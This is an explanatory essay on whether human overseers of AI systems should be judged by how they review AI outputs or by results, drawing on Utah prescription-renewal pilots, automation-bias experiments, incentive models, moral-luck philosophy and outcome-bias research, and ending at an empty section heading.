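# Evaluating human overseers of AI by their process rather than their results

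## Judging the person who checks an AI's work

In human oversight of AI, a person checks what an AI system produces and can approve, change or reject it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices how EU institutions handle personal data, uses a slightly stricter definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), under which the person must actively monitor the system, evaluate its decisions and be able to intervene. The EU's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, and companies promise it to customers in their policies, as the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* notes. Employers, regulators and courts must then judge whether an overseer is any good. They can look at how the overseer reviewed the AI's work or at how things turned out, and the two methods can give opposite verdicts on the same person.

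Utah is running a pilot with the company Doctronic in which an AI system handles requests to renew prescriptions that a licensed provider has already written. The system verifies the medication, screens for new side effects, checks allergies and drug interactions, and assesses whether the treatment still works. In the pilot's first phase, a licensed physician reviews and approves every AI-generated renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

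The Utah physician receives the AI's recommendation and the information it gathered from the patient. The physician may study or ignore that information before approving the renewal or withholding it and asking for more. Most oversight jobs work this way, but some overseers have much more evidence than others. A lawyer checking an AI-drafted brief can look up the cases it cites. A loan officer who sees only a credit score can check little beyond whether the score looks plausible. Even the physician depends on the AI having asked the patient the right questions.

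Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. The sample is small, the data came from Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent review. Still, the physicians were clearly not approving everything, though the agreement rate doesn't show how closely they read the recommendations they agreed with.

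"Process" means what the overseer read, checked, weighed and recorded before deciding, and how long they took. "Outcome" means what followed from the decision, including whether the approved output proved right and whether anyone was harmed. A wrong output can be approved without causing harm, as when a patient takes an unsuitable drug for 30 days and feels fine. The EDPS makes a roughly similar distinction. It calls oversight "meaningful" when the person is actively involved and is more than a formality, and "effective" when their involvement tangibly improves outcomes. The two terms overlap, though, because the EDPS also expects meaningful oversight to improve the quality of decisions.

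### Careful and careless reviews, good and bad results

A review can be careful or careless, and the result can be good or bad. The examples below are invented but fit the Utah physician's job.

| Review and result | Example | Verdict on process | Verdict on outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful, good | The physician reads the patient's answers, checks for interactions and approves. The patient stays well. | Good | Good |
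| Careful, bad | The physician makes the same checks and approves. The patient has told nobody about a herbal remedy that interacts with the drug, and falls ill. | Good | Bad |
| Careless, good | The physician approves without opening the file. The AI's recommendation was sound, and the patient stays well. | Bad | Good |
| Careless, bad | The physician approves without opening the file. It mentions a side effect that should have stopped the renewal, and the patient falls ill. | Bad | Bad |

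Evaluating by process and evaluating by results lead to the same judgment when a careful physician's patient stays well or a careless physician's patient falls ill. The judgments differ when a careful physician's patient falls ill or a careless physician's patient stays well.

The careful physician with the sick patient gets most of the attention. There is a complaint, maybe a lawsuit, and the investigators already know the outcome, which tends to make the decision look worse to them than it was (psychologists call this outcome bias). Nobody investigates the careless physician whose patient is healthy, and an employer who goes by results will count that renewal as a success. If the AI is reliable, nearly all careless reviews will turn out this way.

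### Why a reliable AI makes the problem harder

Inattention is harder to notice in an overseer than in most workers, because the AI has already done the work, usually correctly. In most jobs, a person who stops paying attention starts producing bad work, and somebody eventually notices.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, put this in a simple model. Let p be the probability that the AI's output is wrong, and let q be the probability that the reviewer catches an error when there is one. The final output is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses it, which happens with probability p(1 − q). Accuracy is therefore

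1 − p(1 − q).

A reviewer who catches nothing has q = 0 and an accuracy of 1 − p. A perfect reviewer has q = 1 and an accuracy of 1. The whole difference between them is p. If the AI errs one time in ten, total inattention costs ten percentage points of accuracy. If it errs one time in a thousand, total inattention costs a tenth of a point, and an employer would need a lot of cases to notice. (The model assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct output. Real ones sometimes do.)

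The same arithmetic makes paying reviewers for accuracy more expensive as p falls. If an employer pays a reward R for each correct output, extra effort that raises q by a small amount raises accuracy by only p times that amount, so the reviewer's expected gain from the effort is proportional to R × p. To keep the reviewer working equally hard when p halves, the employer has to double R. Yin and colleagues prove that for linear reward schemes like this one and risk-neutral workers, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Under any rule that bases pay on accuracy alone and pays more for more accurate work, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort still goes to infinity as p goes to zero, though the bound they prove for this general case grows more slowly. The same result applies to random spot checks of ordinary outputs.

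The underlying idea comes from Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, who call it the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* notes the odd implication that a rational firm might prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps the humans attentive.

It is unclear how much of this applies to physicians. The reviewers in the model work only for money, whereas physicians also have licences to protect and presumably care about the patient. According to the Wharton article, professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when the AI rarely fails, but this is a psychological claim that the model cannot establish. The point about records is stronger because a reviewer who does not read the files will have a record that looks good, whatever their motives.

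A second Utah pilot shows how this could matter. The company Legion uses AI to renew psychiatric medications, and the Utah Department of Commerce allows looser review only if physicians agree with the AI often enough. A physician reviews each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes out, and the agreement rate must exceed 98%. For the next 1,000 requests, the review happens after the prescription goes out, and the required rate rises to 99%. After that, reviewers check only a random monthly sample.

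These thresholds are a sensible test of the AI if the physicians form their own view of each case. But a physician who approved all 250 requests without reading them would report 100% agreement, and the AI would pass, so careless review would help to reduce later review. There is no sign that this has happened in Utah, and Legion must also report complaints and adverse health outcomes. Still, any scheme that relaxes oversight because the overseers agree with the AI carries this risk. Such staged schemes are spreading. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a newer one, with three stages of physician review, for an AI that writes first prescriptions for acne.

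### Automation bias

The reviewers in the payment model deliberately skip checking to save effort, but people also rely on automated systems without meaning to. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of it, acting on the system's wrong advice and overlooking problems the system fails to flag. The AI Act requires overseers to stay alert to this tendency.

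*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an experiment led from Harvard Business School, tested how AI advice changes the decisions of people who screen proposals. Working with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures, the researchers recruited 72 experts and 156 community screeners to decide which of 48 real submissions to a health equity challenge should advance. Screeners made some decisions alone and others after seeing a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, either bare or with a written rationale. Those with AI advice were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a submission than those working alone. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when its recommendation included a rationale. Experts were as susceptible to the AI's influence as community screeners.

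Following the AI is a bias only if the AI is wrong or the person would have done better by checking. The results on this are mixed. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later version covering 3,002 decisions, reports that both groups with AI outperformed the group without it. The rationales increased compliance but did not improve quality. The most recent version, described in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), finds that the rationales made people less likely to override the AI when it was wrong. In particular, screeners rejected more submissions that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

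These results suggest that good process and good outcomes don't always go together. Screeners who got the AI's recommendation without a rationale relied on it and made better decisions than those who worked alone, so judged by results, some deference was the right policy. But screeners who were also given a persuasive rationale did less checking of their own.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives a cleaner measure of what happens when the AI is wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.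 The results do not carry over directly to practice, because the researchers made up the suggestions and 12 errors in 40 is a far higher rate than would be tolerated in any tool in Utah, but they do show that expertise only partly protects against wrong suggestions.

Other studies find much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples with AI support, and in 38 of them (about 7%) the expert abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice. The rate is so low partly because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right and there was no bad advice to follow. It may also be low because the experts recorded their own estimates before they saw the AI's. As far as the state's account goes, the Utah physician does not have to do this. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect AI advice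 in 9% of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9%.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested domain experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the nine tested online workers, who had no stake in the answer and had reason to hurry. The survey's suggestion that motivation explains much of the effect seems plausible, though the radiologists were experts on a familiar task and still did badly. Training does not reliably prevent the bias either. NEJM Clinician reports a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. Those who received flawed ChatGPT suggestions still reasoned significantly worse than those who received sound ones.

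Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, find that people reduce their effort when the AI is confident. They also find that people give the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrate their own information. An overseer can therefore make little effort and still override the AI too often, so the override rate (the share of outputs that the overseer changes or rejects) is not proof of careful review when it is high, or of carelessness when it is low.

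### Two reviewers and 1,000 outputs

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong but not marked as wrong. Two people review the full set. The careful reviewer examines the evidence behind each output and catches 70% of the errors. The rubber-stamper rejects the occasional glaring mistake but approves everything else without a review that could have led to rejection, and catches 5%. In the notation of Yin and colleagues, the error rate p is 0.02, and the share of errors caught, q, is 0.7 for the careful reviewer and 0.05 for the rubber-stamper.

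These catch rates are assumed for illustration. The radiologists who saw wrong suggestions got about 20% to 45% of the mammograms right, depending on experience, so a reviewer who catches 70% of errors would be very good and one who catches 5% would be very bad. The set-up also ignores correct outputs that a reviewer rejects by mistake, which in Utah would leave patients waiting for drugs they need.

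## The argument for judging process, premise by premise

The case for judging overseers by process rests on four premises:

1. The results of an overseer's work depend largely on the AI and on luck.
2. Employers, regulators and courts should judge people on what they control.
3. They can observe an overseer's process well enough to judge it.
4. Better process yields better results over time.

Even if results are a poor or unfair measure, judging overseers by their process is better only if someone can observe that process and if improving it does some good.

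### How little results reveal

In the example of 1,000 outputs, the careful reviewer misses 6 of the 20 errors and the rubber-stamper misses 19. An employer who knew these numbers could easily tell the two apart, but many errors are never discovered. Some do no harm, and sometimes a patient falls ill and nobody connects the illness with the prescription. If one missed error in ten is discovered, the employer should expect to see 0.6 failures from the careful reviewer and 1.9 from the rubber-stamper.

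The actual counts will vary around these averages. If failures are rare and independent of each other, they roughly follow a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of seeing exactly k failures when the expected number is m is

m^k × e^(−m) / k!

For a spotless record, k is 0 and the formula reduces to e^(−m), which gives the careful reviewer about a 55% chance of one and the rubber-stamper about 15%. A spotless record is some evidence of care, since the careful reviewer is 3.7 times as likely to have one. A single visible failure is almost no evidence either way, because the chance of exactly one is 33% for the careful reviewer and 28% for the rubber-stamper. An employer who disciplines people after one failure is reacting to a result that is slightly more likely for a careful reviewer. If the employer ranks the two by visible failures, the rubber-stamper does at least as well as the careful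 reviewer about 31% of the time.

All this assumes that both people review the same AI. If the careful reviewer's AI made 63 errors per 1,000 outputs, the careful reviewer would let 19 through, the same number as the rubber-stamper working with the better AI.

People who measure the quality of medical care face the same difficulty. According to *Benchmarking Strategies for Measuring the Quality of Healthcare*, outcome measures become less indicative, and process measures more useful, as the focus narrows to hospitals and then to individual doctors. *Performance management of generalist care for hospitalised multimorbid patients* adds that outcomes reflect the work of a whole team. *The Search for an Outcome Variable That Measures Both Quality and Processes*, which uses data from cardiac surgery in Amsterdam, suggests that a process index may be the better measure where deaths are few, because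 mortality rates fluctuate so much there. An overseer of AI also has few visible failures and shares responsibility for them with the AI system, although these sources do not discuss AI.

A sceptic could answer that this is only a complaint about small samples, and that results become informative again with more cases or when more of the errors are discovered. The table keeps the two reviewers' catch rates fixed and changes the other numbers.

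| Situation | Expected visible failures (careful / rubber-stamper) | Chance of a spotless record (careful / rubber-stamper) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 outputs, 2% wrong, one missed error in ten found | 0.6 / 1.9 | 55% / 15% |
| 250 outputs, otherwise the same | 0.15 / 0.48 | 86% / 62% |
| 1,000 outputs, half of missed errors found | 3 / 9.5 | 5% / under 0.01% |
| 10,000 outputs, one missed error in ten found | 6 / 19 | 0.2% / practically nil |
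| 1,000 outputs, 0.2% wrong, one missed error in ten found | 0.06 / 0.19 | 94% / 83% |

With 10,000 outputs, an employer who flagged every reviewer with 12 or more visible failures would wrongly flag about 2% of careful reviewers and miss about 3.5% of rubber-stampers. That is a good test, but finding every missed error in the original 1,000 outputs would work at least as well.

So the sceptic is right that the first premise holds only for some jobs. But many overseers will never produce enough results to be judged by them. A physician who reviews 40 renewals a day needs about a year to review 10,000, and the company may have replaced the AI by then. The first stage of Legion's pilot in Utah covers only 250 requests. Errors may also come in clusters, as when an AI repeats one mistake across many files, and clustered failures are less informative than the same number of independent ones. With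 a better AI that errs in only 0.2% of outputs, the employer would need 100,000 outputs to see the same 6 visible failures against 19.

### Control and moral luck

The two careless physicians from the earlier examples each approved a renewal without opening the file. One patient fell ill and the other stayed well. Neither physician knew which file they had. Is one physician more to blame than the other?

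The second premise implies that they are equally to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the underlying idea the Control Principle, which holds that we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. So we should not assess two people differently if the only other differences between them come from things neither could control.

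Most people's judgments do not fit this principle. In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) describes a truck driver who has neglected to have the brakes checked. If the brakes fail when a child runs into the road, the driver will feel to blame for the child's death. If no child appears, the driver is just as negligent but has only a minor lapse to regret. Nagel also describes someone who leaves a baby in a bath with the water running. While rushing back upstairs, they know that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if it has not. Nagel suggests that in cases of negligence, overall blame seems to correspond to the degree of fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome.

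Nagel thinks the problem has no satisfactory solution, and he does not conclude that the Control Principle is false. On reflection, it seems irrational to blame a driver for where a child happened to run, yet people return to their ordinary judgments as soon as the argument is over.

Bernard Williams, who coined the phrase "moral luck", gives two examples in an essay reproduced by Information Philosopher. In the first, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of the driver's own. The driver will feel something that no spectator feels, which Williams calls agent-regret, and we would have doubts about a driver who got over it too easily. In the second, a painter loosely based on Gauguin abandons his family to pursue his art. Williams argues that only success could justify this choice, and that the painter cannot know in advance whether he will succeed. Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky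 escape*, points out that Nagel is mainly concerned with how much blame people deserve, whereas Williams asks whether luck can take someone partly outside ordinary moral assessment.

Some philosophers think results rightly affect blame, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several versions of this view. Michael Moore points out that we feel more guilt when we cause harm and more resentment towards people who succeed in causing it. He argues that the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. Michael Otsuka holds that people are blameworthy only if they could have avoided blame entirely, but that once they take a wrongful risk, the resulting harm can increase their blame.

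Robert Hartman compares three would-be killers. One sneezes and never pulls the trigger, one fires but a bird intercepts the bullet, and one hits the target. Hartman argues that if luck in circumstances makes the first less blameworthy than the second, luck in results should make the second less blameworthy than the third. This reasoning is also a problem for judging process. How closely a reviewer reads depends partly on temperament, training and the number of files the employer sends, and the reviewer did not choose all of these. Applied strictly, the Control Principle would leave little of the reviewer's process to judge.

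One reply from opponents of moral luck is that results are often evidence of fault. We rarely know exactly how careless somebody was, and a bad result makes serious carelessness more likely. Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery found experimental support for this. When participants compared two scenarios that differed only in outcome, they tended to judge both agents equally blameworthy. Participants who saw only one scenario blamed the agent more if the outcome was harmful, almost entirely because they judged that agent more negligent. Using results as evidence is compatible with the Control Principle, but this doesn't justify counting results when the judge already knows everything the decision-maker knew, as in the experiments in Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988).

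Michael Zimmerman replies that results change how many things a person is responsible for, but not how blameworthy the person is. On this view, only the physician with the sick patient is responsible for an illness, but both physicians are equally blameworthy. David Enoch compares moral judgment to assessing a basketball coach who chooses a player for the last shot of a tied game. We can assess the choice by the probabilities the coach had, whether or not the shot goes in, and Enoch thinks this assessment predicts the coach's future decisions better than the score does.

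The Gauguin case looks like the hardest one for the second premise, but Williams limits where it applies. In a continuing series of routine decisions, regret is mainly about how one deliberated. A trustee may not gamble with children's money, even if the children would get all the profits, and winning does not remove the objection. An overseer makes routine decisions on other people's behalf, so the trustee seems a much closer comparison than Gauguin.

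The philosophical dispute also matters less for overseers than it first appears. Both sides mostly agree about the careful physician whose patient falls ill. Nagel's truck driver has nothing to reproach themselves for if they are entirely without fault, and on the multiplication pattern, zero fault gives zero blame however serious the outcome. Otsuka's view also spares people who took no wrongful risk. The two sides disagree about how much worse to think of a careless physician after somebody has been harmed. An employer deciding whom to trust with the next 1,000 files doesn't need to settle this, because a careless physician is just as likely to miss the next error whether or not the last patient was harmed. The harm does matter to a court deciding who should pay for an injury.

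### Observing a reviewer at work

Much of a review happens in the reviewer's head. An employer can see that a physician opened a file and kept it on the screen for two minutes, but not whether the physician thought about it. If the employer rewards the visible signs, reviewers have a reason to produce them without thinking about the file.

Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, a Nobel Prize lecture, sets out a model that fits this worry. Let e₁ be useful effort and e₂ be effort that only looks useful. The employer values e₁ alone, but can measure only their sum:

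x = e₁ + e₂

A reward for x pays for both useful effort (e₁) and worthless activity (e₂). For a physician, e₁ might be checking drug interactions and e₂ leaving a file open while doing something else. The stronger the reward, the more the employer spends on worthless activity, so the best reward is weaker than it would be if x measured only useful effort.

A related problem arises when a worker has two useful tasks and only one is easy to measure. If an employer pays reviewers for each file they finish, they lose money by spending time on difficult files, so they hurry. Holmström shows that when two tasks both matter and compete directly for the same time, and the employer cannot measure one of them at all, rewarding neither can be best.

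These are good reasons for caution about rewarding process, but people game results too. Holmström's own examples include Wells Fargo managers who met sales targets by opening accounts without customers' knowledge and Atlanta teachers who corrected their students' test answers. A reviewer who must avoid visible failures could reject every doubtful output or discourage complaints. The third premise can hold even if process is not transparent, as long as the evidence about it is good enough to improve on results alone. How good that evidence is depends on how hard it is to fake, and some kinds are much harder to fake than others.

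### Whether careful review gives better results

Careful reviewers can get worse results than careless ones, because they sometimes reject correct outputs. Of the 1,000 outputs in the running example, 980 are correct. Suppose the careful reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of these, or about 20, and the rubber-stamper rejects none of them. The careful reviewer then makes about 26 mistakes (6 missed errors and 20 wrongful rejections), while the rubber-stamper makes 19. Careless review would therefore give better results if the two kinds of mistake were equally bad.

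Missing an error and wrongly rejecting a correct output are usually not equally bad. If missing an error is ten times as bad, the careful reviewer does better overall as long as they wrongly reject fewer than about 13% of correct outputs. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the limit is about 1.3%. So the fourth premise depends on how often reviewers reject correct outputs and how much that matters. Since some deference to the AI improved decisions in the MIT Solve experiment, a rule that made every reviewer start from scratch could easily do harm.

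The medical evidence is mixed on whether better process is associated with better outcomes. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates*, a systematic review of 36 studies on mortality and quality of care, found that even studies with the same approach reached conflicting conclusions. One study that checked case notes against a list of recommended processes found lower mortality in hospitals that followed them more closely, but another did not. *Global quantitative indices reflecting provider process-of-care* quotes a warning that measuring process and reporting performance may not improve outcomes. *Hospital quality measures*, a study of French hospitals, states that process indicators must be strongly associated with health outcomes before they are used to assess quality.

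Some of these disappointing results could arise because mortality is a noisy measure of care: so many other things affect who dies that they can hide a real effect of good process. But the noise is not evidence that the effect exists, and supporters of process still have to show that the practices they want to enforce do some good.

They can do this by pooling results. One reviewer's record may be almost uninformative, but if 100 reviewers follow one procedure and another 100 follow a different one, the comparison covers 200,000 outputs. With the catch rates in the running example, the employer would expect about 60 visible failures under the better procedure and 190 under the worse one, a difference too large to attribute to luck. The employer can then hold individuals to the better procedure, whatever happens in their own few cases. The defensible form of the fourth premise, as I prefer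 to read it, is that the employer should use results to choose the procedure and process to check who follows it.

### The informativeness principle

In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) studies a principal, such as an employer, who cannot see how hard an agent works and must base the agent's pay on something observable. He shows that an additional signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about the agent's effort that the existing measures do not. Economists call this result the informativeness principle, and Steven Shavell also published it in 1979.

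Let e be effort, x the results, and y some other signal, such as a record of how the reviewer worked. The signal y is worthless exactly when the following equation holds at all levels of effort, whatever the results and the record turn out to be:

f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) × h(y | x)

The left side is the probability (or probability density) of seeing results x and record y together, given effort e. On the right side, effort appears only in the term for results. Once the employer knows x, the chance of seeing any particular y is the same whether the reviewer worked hard or not, so looking at y adds no information about effort. Statisticians would call x a "sufficient statistic" for effort. *Global quantitative indices reflecting provider process-of-care* quotes the view that hospital mortality is unlikely to be a sufficient statistic for quality.

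Holmström's 1979 paper proves that even a very noisy signal can do more good than harm. Workers dislike pay that varies at random, but the employer can give the signal a small weight, which adds almost no risk and still improves incentives. Even casual supervision is therefore worth something, provided it costs nothing.

Suppose an employer inspects how a reviewer handled one file. A careful reviewer passes the inspection 80% of the time and a rubber-stamper passes 40% of the time, so it is a poor test. The employer initially thinks the reviewer is equally likely to be careful or a rubber-stamper, and for each type of reviewer, the inspection result and the visible failures are independent. The table gives the probability that the reviewer is careful after 1,000 outputs.

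| Visible failures | Results alone | Results plus a passed inspection | Results plus a failed inspection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 79% | 88% | 55% |
| 1 | 54% | 70% | 28% |
| 2 | 27% | 42% | 11% |
| 3 | 10% | 19% | 4% |

The inspection helps most when there is one visible failure, because that result alone barely changes the employer's initial estimate. But results matter too, since a passed inspection alone would put the probability at 67%, and three visible failures bring it down to 19%. An employer who ignored either measure would lose information. Judging by process alone would make sense only if the employer could observe effort so well that results added no information.

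The principle also excludes some information about results. Holmström gives the example of insurance against burglary. If precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglar takes, the customer should pay a fixed deductible after any burglary, because the size of the loss reveals nothing more about the precautions. Similarly, a missed error is evidence about how carefully a physician reads, but how ill the patient became afterwards may not be. This is a different rule from the pattern of blame that Nagel describes, where seriousness multiplies fault. (Severity would be informative if dangerous errors were easier to spot, since missing an obvious danger suggests greater carelessness.)

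Accountants call their version of the second premise the controllability principle, which holds that an agent's pay should depend only on what the agent controls. Holmström argues that the principle, properly interpreted, means using the most informative measure available, even if it includes things the agent does not control. An overseer does not control colleagues' failures, but if everyone reviewing the same AI has a bad month, the AI is probably the cause. Comparing colleagues filters out some of the luck, though it can discourage them from helping each other.

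*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* notes that economists regard the principle as perhaps the most robust result in this field, although the original proof makes technical assumptions. The principle's practical limits matter more here. An employer can't use it to work out how much a signal is worth, and inspecting a reviewer's work takes time. The basic model also has only one kind of effort, so it leaves out reviewers who put effort into looking careful.

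Holmström's 1979 paper mentions two ways to save money, investigating only after bad results or at random. In the running example, investigating only after bad results would work badly, because about 45% of careful reviewers would face an investigation after 1,000 outputs and 15% of rubber-stampers would escape one. Random inspections of how people work avoid this problem because they can expose a careless review even when the AI was right.

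### Where results are the better measure

Results are the better measure when they are frequent, quickly known and attributable to the reviewer. For example, a clerk might check the amounts that an AI has read from 1,000 invoices a day, and the accounts department might find nearly every mistake within a week when it reconciles the payments. At the error and catch rates used above, a careful clerk would let through about 6 mistakes a day and a rubber-stamper about 19, so the employer has little reason to record how long each invoice stays on the screen.

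Tomasik (2013), in *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?*, draws a similar line. Judging by results works well for small actions that people repeat often and where failure does little harm. Where people get only a few attempts and failure would be disastrous, Tomasik recommends asking whether they chose the option with the best expected value at the time. Most employers combine the two approaches, partly because effort is hard to measure and partly because employees dislike pay that depends on luck. By this test, the clerk's employer can learn from mistakes as they happen, but a hospital should not wait until patients are injured to find out which physicians are reading the files.

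Even when results arrive quickly, an employer may not be able to tell who is responsible for them. If a second clerk checks the same invoices, few mistakes may remain because of the second clerk rather than the first. The employer would have to record what each clerk caught, or compare clerks who work alone on similar invoices from the same AI.

Where these conditions hold, judging by results also means the employer doesn't have to define good process in advance. An experienced clerk may see at a glance that an amount is wrong, and a rule requiring two minutes per invoice would penalise the clerk for this skill. Tomasik similarly notes that people are worse at catching a baseball if they try to reason it out.

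## Outcome bias in judging other people's decisions

An evaluator judging how an overseer reviewed a case often already knows how the case turned out. Sometimes the result is the only reason for the evaluation, as when a committee opens a file because a patient fell ill. Experiments since the 1970s have found that knowing the result changes how people judge the decision, and they have found this in practising doctors and auditors as well as students.

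### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

People show outcome bias when they rate the same decision, made with the same information, as better or worse because of how it turned out. They show hindsight bias when, after learning an outcome, they overestimate how foreseeable it was.

Suppose a patient's file lists a 1 in 100 risk of a bad reaction to a drug. The physician judges the benefit to be worth that risk and approves the renewal, and the patient reacts badly. An evaluator agrees that the risk was 1 in 100, but rates the approval as worse than an identical one for a patient who stayed well. This is outcome bias without hindsight bias, because the reaction changed the evaluator's rating of the decision but not their estimate of the risk. An evaluator who insisted that anyone could have seen the reaction coming would show hindsight bias, and would probably rate the decision lower for that reason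 as well.

Baron and Hershey describe two ways an outcome can affect how people rate a decision. Knowing the outcome can change how probable it seems to have been, which then affects the rating, or the outcome can affect the rating directly. Their experiments block the first effect by stating the probabilities, but outside the laboratory both can occur at once.

In the classic 1975 work on hindsight bias, Fischhoff told people how a story had ended and asked what probability people who did not know the ending would have assigned to that ending. Their answers were higher than the probabilities those people actually gave.

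*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested whether knowing the outcome changes how people judge a decision about precautions. One group of participants decided whether a city should take a precaution against flood damage, and about three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Another group learned that the city had declined the precaution and that a flood had followed, and a majority found the city negligent. The second group also gave higher estimates of the probability of a flood, so hindsight bias probably explains at least part of the difference. An employer who asks after an incident whether the overseer should have made one more check is in the second group's position.

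### Baron and Hershey's five experiments

In the first of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a 55-year-old man has had to stop work because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. Students at the University of Pennsylvania, instructed to evaluate the quality of the thinking, rated the decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

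The experimenters asked about thinking rather than blame because there are practical reasons, apart from the dispute over moral luck, for punishing people more when they cause more harm. It is harder to see how a death on the operating table could make the earlier thinking worse.

| Experiment | Subjects | What they judged | Effect of a good outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 15 medical decisions | 0.70 points higher on a scale from −3 to 3 |
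| 2 | 41 | 12 medical decisions | 3.5 to 5.0 points higher on a scale from −30 to 30, depending on the type of case |
| 3 | 40 | 16 choices between sums of money and gambles | 9.9 points higher on the same scale |
| 4 | 29 | 12 medical decisions | 2.9 points higher on the same scale, and 3.4 points higher on a competence scale from 0 to 100 |
| 5 | 111 | Another student's bets on cards | 18 people became more willing to let the student bet for them and 1 less willing (after losses, 5 and 20) |

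The average effects are modest, between about 3% and 17% of the length of the scale. In the first experiment, subjects gave the two versions of a case the same rating 46% of the time. But each subject saw both versions, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so this design probably understates the effect.

A subject in the medical cases might suspect that the physician knew something the description left out. The third experiment used gambles to rule this out. In one of them, a man can take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Subjects learned that a fair roulette wheel would settle the outcome and that the man had no relevant information that they lacked. They rated his choice to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result affected their ratings even when he turned it down and took the $200, a choice they rated 15.1 if the gamble would have lost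 and 9.3 if it would have won.

The fourth experiment used medical cases again, and its tighter instructions stated that the physician who made the decision did not perform the surgery and had no further information. Subjects also predicted the physician's future competence. Baron and Hershey discarded ratings from subjects who said that outcomes ought to count. The remaining subjects still gave higher ratings after good outcomes, though the effect on decision ratings was smaller than in the two previous experiments.

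In the fifth experiment, a fictional student chooses between an ordinary deck, with equal numbers of red and black cards, and a mystery deck with an unknown mixture. A red card wins $20 for both the student and the subject. The student draws from the mystery deck and then switches to the ordinary deck, after losing in one version and after winning in another. A red card suggests that the mystery deck contains more red cards than black, so the winner should have stayed with it, while the loser was right to switch. Subjects nevertheless became more willing to trust the winner, who had been lucky but made the worse decision, and less willing to trust the loser.

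One explanation for outcome bias is that a patient's death draws attention to arguments against operating that already applied when the decision was made. The second experiment supported this explanation for surgery decisions made by physicians, but not for those made by patients or for decisions about tests. Some people also seem to regard luck as a personal quality. One subject thought a good outcome showed that the physician "has good luck with his decisions".

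### A larger replication

Twenty students is a small sample for such an influential experiment. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated part of it with 692 people recruited online. They preregistered their main hypotheses and analyses, and used only the heart operation scenario, varying whether the physician or the patient made the decision and whether the operation succeeded. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. This is also closer to real evaluation, where a decision has only one outcome.

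The effect was larger than in the original study. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, and the patient's scored 1.76 and 0.90. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual ratings. It was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 for the same cases in 1988.

The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because the designs differ. The replication may also overstate the effect. Participants had to correctly answer a question about whether the operation had succeeded before rating the decision, which may have suggested that the outcome mattered. Since everyone learned an outcome, the experiment cannot show whether success raised the ratings or death lowered them.

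The replication also complicates a well-known finding from the original. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their first subjects whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no, though all seven had done so. In the replication, only 44 people said that the outcome should not count. Their ratings still depended on it (1.71 after success, 0.96 after death), but with so few people the size of the effect is very uncertain. Most participants thought the outcome should count, although some may have been justifying the rating they had just given. Those who believed it should count were following their own standard when they let it affect their ratings. An employer who wants overseers judged by process therefore can't assume that the evaluators agree with that approach.

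### Doctors who judge other doctors

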